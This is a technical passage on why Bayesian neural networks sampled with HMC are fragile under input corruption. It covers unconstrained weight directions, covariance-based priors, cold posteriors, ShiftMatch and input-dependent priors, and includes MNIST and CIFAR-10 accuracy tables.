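Izmailov and colleagues tested a fully connected network on MNIST. They computed the principal components of the training images, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along the components with almost no variation, the first-layer weights in the HMC samples followed the prior almost exactly, while the MAP solution's weights were close to zero. They then added noise to test images along selected components. HMC and the MAP solution were about equally robust to noise along the 50 components with the highest variance. With noise along the 50 lowest, HMC lost a lot of accuracy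 and the MAP solution lost very little. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of scores because they varied the proposed cause directly.

The table gives accuracy on several corruptions for the same kind of network.

| Test images | MAP solution | Factorised Gaussian | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
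| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Raised brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

HMC's performance drops most under noise and raised brightness. Noise adds variation in every direction, including directions that were constant in training. Moving a digit sideways leaves the variation within small patches unchanged, and HMC with a convolutional network did well on shifted, rotated, sheared and rescaled digits. Noise was also the worst kind of corruption for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

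Results with little training data support the same explanation, since a small data set leaves more directions unconstrained. After training on 50 images, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy on ordinary test digits, compared with 66.4% for the MAP solution. With 1,000 images, both reached about 90%.

The explanation fits blur less well. The ResNet-20 samples were vulnerable to blur as well as noise, but blurring makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so it should reduce the variation along the neglected directions of a patch.

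The original HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues explained the failure differently. Each HMC sample fits the training data less well than a trained network does, and averaging the samples makes up for this on ordinary images but not on noisy ones. On digits with strong noise, a single HMC sample was right about 20% of the time and a trained network nearly 60%. The two explanations are compatible, because random weights in unused directions would make single samples less accurate under noise. But if poor individual samples were the whole problem, HMC should also have done badly on shifted and rotated digits.

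### Why ensembles and other approximations escape

Each member of a deep ensemble is approximately a MAP solution, so its weights in the unused directions are close to zero, and the ensemble's averaged predictions share the robustness of a MAP solution. Weight decay pushes these weights toward zero, but it isn't always necessary. Without it, they stay near their starting values, which are usually small, because they get no gradient from the data. On MNIST, networks trained without weight decay were about as robust as those trained with it, while larger starting weights made networks less robust to most corruptions.

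The ensemble is therefore robust partly because it omits some of the posterior's uncertainty. SWAG and dropout benefit in a similar way. Weight decay has already shrunk the unused directions by the time SWAG starts saving weights, and dropout starts from a network that is close to a MAP solution.

A fully optimised factorised Gaussian has the same weakness as HMC on dead pixels. The weight of a dead pixel has no effect on the data fit, and any departure from the prior adds a penalty, so maximising the ELBO should return the weight to its prior. The two methods differ on other linear dependences, where the unconstrained direction combines several weights. The factorised Gaussian is far too narrow along that direction, as in the earlier example of two correlated weights.

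An error in the approximation thus protects it from noise. In the table, the factorised Gaussian scored eight points below the MAP solution under Gaussian noise, while HMC scored 27 points below it. Dead pixels in the fully connected network's input may account for some of the factorised Gaussian's eight-point gap. A Gaussian that can represent every correlation would have the true posterior's problem in full.

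None of these explanations accounts for SGLD, the most robust method on corrupted CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues ran it with a step size of 0.000001 and 512 steps per pass through the data. At that rate, a weight with no gradient from the data needs roughly 390 passes to cross the prior's width of 0.447, and the burn-in alone lasted 1,000 passes. SGLD should therefore have returned to the prior in the unused directions too, so the linear-dependence account does not explain why it was so much more robust than HMC.

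### A prior shaped by the training inputs

The prior may cause the problem, but switching to a heavy-tailed one did not fix it. In tests on MNIST, HMC with a Laplace or Student-t prior still did far worse than the MAP solution under Gaussian noise, raised brightness and fog. Changing the scale of the Gaussian prior did not close the gap either, perhaps because a narrower prior also shrinks the weights that the network needs.

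Izmailov and colleagues instead shrink only the directions in which the training images hardly vary. Their prior, which they call EmpCov, gives the first-layer weights the distribution

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. Along a principal component with variance $\sigma_i^2$, the prior variance is $\alpha\sigma_i^2 + \epsilon$. A dead pixel has zero variance, so its weight has a prior variance of only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, for example, the 100 dead pixels would add a standard deviation of 0.1 to a unit's input instead of 4.5. For convolutional layers, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the image patches. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

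With this prior, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles for a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The gains were largest under noise and when the test images came from a different collection. But it left several weaknesses:

- **Brightness and fog:** For a convolutional network on MNIST, the prior raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, but it barely helped with raised brightness or fog and slightly hurt accuracy on images with an added stripe.
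- **Contrast:** On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, HMC remained worse than the MAP solution.
- **Misleading features:** In one test, ten pixels revealed the class in training but not at test time. A fully connected network had a log-likelihood of −1.146 with the new prior and −0.598 with the ordinary one. The misleading pixels varied a lot in training, so the new prior allowed them large weights.

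The network fails on brightened images for a different reason. Adding a constant $b$ to every pixel adds $b$ times the sum of a filter's weights to that filter's output at every position. In the corrupted digits, raised brightness shifts the pixels by 1.44 standard deviations. These experiments used a prior with variance 0.01, under which the weights of a 5 by 5 filter have a sum with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a typical shift in the filter's output is about 0.7. That can switch off a ReLU unit across the whole image. A second prior, which pulls the sum of each filter's weights towards zero, greatly improved accuracy under brightness and fog but did nothing for Gaussian noise, so each prior helped with the kind of corruption it was designed for.

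### Why a lower temperature helps only with some noise

A cold posterior sharpens the prior as well as the likelihood, so the variance of a weight that the data do not constrain falls from 0.2 to $0.2\,T$. At $T = 0.01$, the 100 dead pixels add a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 4.5. In the original HMC study, a cold posterior with $T = 0.001$ closed the gap to ordinary training on noisy digits. A tempered posterior, which sharpens only the likelihood, would not help because the likelihood does not depend on these weights.

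Results on other corruptions were disappointing. For a convolutional network on MNIST, a temperature of 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but hurt accuracy on brighter and striped images, and it did not significantly improve the average over all corruptions. The gain on CIFAR-10 was also marginal.

A likely reason is that thick and thin digits differ in overall brightness, so brightness is not an unused direction. The training data constrain how the network responds to it, and sharpening the posterior does not remove that response. This would also explain why the covariance-based prior, which shrinks the unused directions too, failed on brightness and fog.

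### Correcting every layer

Linear dependence in the input may not be the whole story. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, tested a correction on the published HMC samples for the ResNet-20, a much larger network than those in the experiments on priors. Their method, ShiftMatch, adjusts the activations at each layer so that a batch of test images has the same mean and spatial covariance as the training images:

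$$H' = \tilde{H}_{\text{test}}\; C_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\; C_{\text{train}}^{1/2} + M_{\text{train}}$$

Here $\tilde{H}_{\text{test}}$ is the test activations minus their mean, $C_{\text{test}}$ and $C_{\text{train}}$ are the test and training covariance matrices, and $M_{\text{train}}$ is the training mean. The formula doesn't change the training data, so the posterior stays the same and the sampling doesn't have to be repeated.

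The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the correction added on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The last column is for a simpler correction that matches only each channel's mean and variance.

| Method | Mildest corruption | Medium | Most severe | Most severe, mean and variance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 2.8 | 7.7 | 13.1 | 8.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.8 | 6.2 | 12.4 | 10.6 |
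| HMC | 5.2 | 12.8 | 24.6 | 21.9 |

The correction improved HMC's accuracy about twice as much as the ensemble's, leaving the two almost equally accurate. Wang and Aitchison present corrected HMC as perhaps the first Bayesian method to convincingly beat plain deep ensembles, but they corrected only HMC in that comparison.

Correcting only the input images worked much worse than correcting the intermediate layers, although it still beat plain HMC. If random first-layer weights were the only problem, correcting the input should have been nearly enough. The result is still consistent with the theory, because a hidden unit that outputs zero for every training image acts as a dead pixel for the next layer. Izmailov and colleagues made this point but did not test how much it matters. The correction also improved the ensemble by 12.4 points, which shows that it repairs damage unrelated to Bayesian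 averaging and so does not isolate the cause.

ShiftMatch needs a batch of test images with similar corruption. Its gains were smaller on a mixture of clean and corrupted images. An application that receives one image at a time could not use it in this form.

In *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (2022), Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues train a single setting of the weights and multiply each hidden unit by a random variable, instead of making the weights random. This noise acts much like corrupting the training images, and a wider spread of noise imitates a greater variety of corruptions. They report better uncertainty estimates on corrupted images.

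### An approximation that depends on the test input

In an ordinary Bayesian network, an unlabelled test image tells us nothing about the weights, so the posterior is the same for a clean photograph and a corrupted one. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, change this by making the prior depend on the test input $x^*$. For classification, its log density is, up to a constant,

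$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_y \log p(y \mid x_i, w) + \sum_y \log p(y \mid x^*, w)$$

The sums over $y$ include all classes, not just the correct one, so the prior density is higher for weights that make uncertain predictions. With two classes, weights that give each class 50% probability at $x^*$ have about 25 times the prior density of weights that give one class 99%, other things being equal.

Their motivating example closely resembles a dead pixel. A model has two input features, and the second always equals 0.5 in training, so the data cannot separate its weight from the bias. When that feature has a different value in a test input, the new term penalises weights that would produce a confident prediction from the unfamiliar value.

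Computing a separate posterior for every test input would take too long, so Slavutsky and Blei train a second network to produce one from a summary of the training data and the features of the test input. The network outputs a factorised Gaussian over the weights. To imitate dataset shift during training, they draw many small random samples from the training set, each of which differs somewhat from the whole. Slavutsky and Blei prove that, with enough samples, at least one will probably be close to the test distribution.

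That guarantee holds only when the test inputs lie in regions that the training data cover. A pixel that is black in every training image is also black in every sample, so the theorem does not apply to the corrupted images on which HMC failed.

The method had the highest accuracy in all six image experiments, ahead of three methods that base uncertainty on a test input's distance from the training data. Three experiments used CIFAR-10 images with two kinds of blur and altered contrast, and the other three used photographs of faces in which an attribute such as heavy makeup was common in training and rare at test time. The training sets already contained some of the shift, since 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images were corrupted.

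Slavutsky and Blei's image experiments measured accuracy, not calibration, although their method is meant to estimate uncertainty. On an artificial classification problem, the method had the lowest calibration error, 0.011 against 0.018 for the closest competitor. The networks were small, and only the last layer had a distribution over its weights, so random first-layer weights could not cause problems. Slavutsky and Blei did not test noise, the corruption that hurt HMC most on CIFAR-10, or compare their method with HMC or deep ensembles.
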